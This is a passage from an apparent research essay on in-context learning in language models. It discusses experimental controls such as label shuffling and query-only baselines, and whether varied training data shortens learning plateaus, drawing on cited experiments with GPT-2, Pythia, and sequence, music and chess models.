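Shuffling can mislead, however, when labels have only two values. Breslow and colleagues try up to 256 random orders and use the one that changes the most outputs. With 64 parity examples split evenly between the two labels, this would reverse about two thirds of the labels. A model that can learn a rule despite some wrong labels might then infer the opposite rule and score below 50%, which would exaggerate the benefit of the true labels. Labels from another pair are a better control for parity.

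Another option is to train a separate model that sees only the query. Its accuracy would be a lower limit on the true floor, since a better model might extract more from the query, so a language model that scores slightly above this limit isn't necessarily using the examples.

Researchers can also change the task so that the floor is known. It is usually clear from a film review whether it is positive, so a model that learned the usual labels in training can ignore the examples and still do well. Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues in which changing the examples' labels had little effect on the models' answers. This resembles a plateau in which a model recognises the type of task but not the specific rule. If each prompt instead randomly assigns three arbitrary labels to the three kinds of review, the floor is exactly one third.

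### Does varied text make training easier?

Kim and colleagues suggest that large language models may succeed partly because their training text is varied, which would make training easier as well as giving the models more to learn. The word-selection results fit this idea. The GPT-2 trained only on four-word selection had a very long plateau, while Pythia learned the skill from text that wasn't designed to teach it. But Pythia was also far larger and had far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

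The synthetic experiments may also overstate how much training on more varied data helps language models. They compare a single task with a handful of tasks, and most of the improvement comes from the first few additions. For parities of two bits, nearly all of the improvement came from the first two extra tasks. Even a narrow collection of text, such as court rulings, already contains many different patterns, so making it more varied might shorten plateaus only slightly.

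Breslow and colleagues also reported results for models trained on other kinds of data. A model trained on integer sequences scored 31.4 percentage points higher with true pairings than with shuffled ones. The gain was only 1.1 points for a model trained on piano music, and a model trained on chess games gained nothing. Every chess game follows the same rules, while each integer sequence tends to have its own, so the results are compatible with a benefit from variety. The difference could also arise because training on integer sequences directly rewards a model for inferring a new rule each time.

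The models also differed in size. The integer-sequence model had about 440 million parameters, while the chess and music models had 50 million each. Breslow and colleagues caution that a different kind of prompt might have revealed the ability in chess. Their experiment also measures what trained models can do, whereas Kim and colleagues' claim is about how fast models learn. Testing that claim would require training the same model on equal amounts of more and less varied text.
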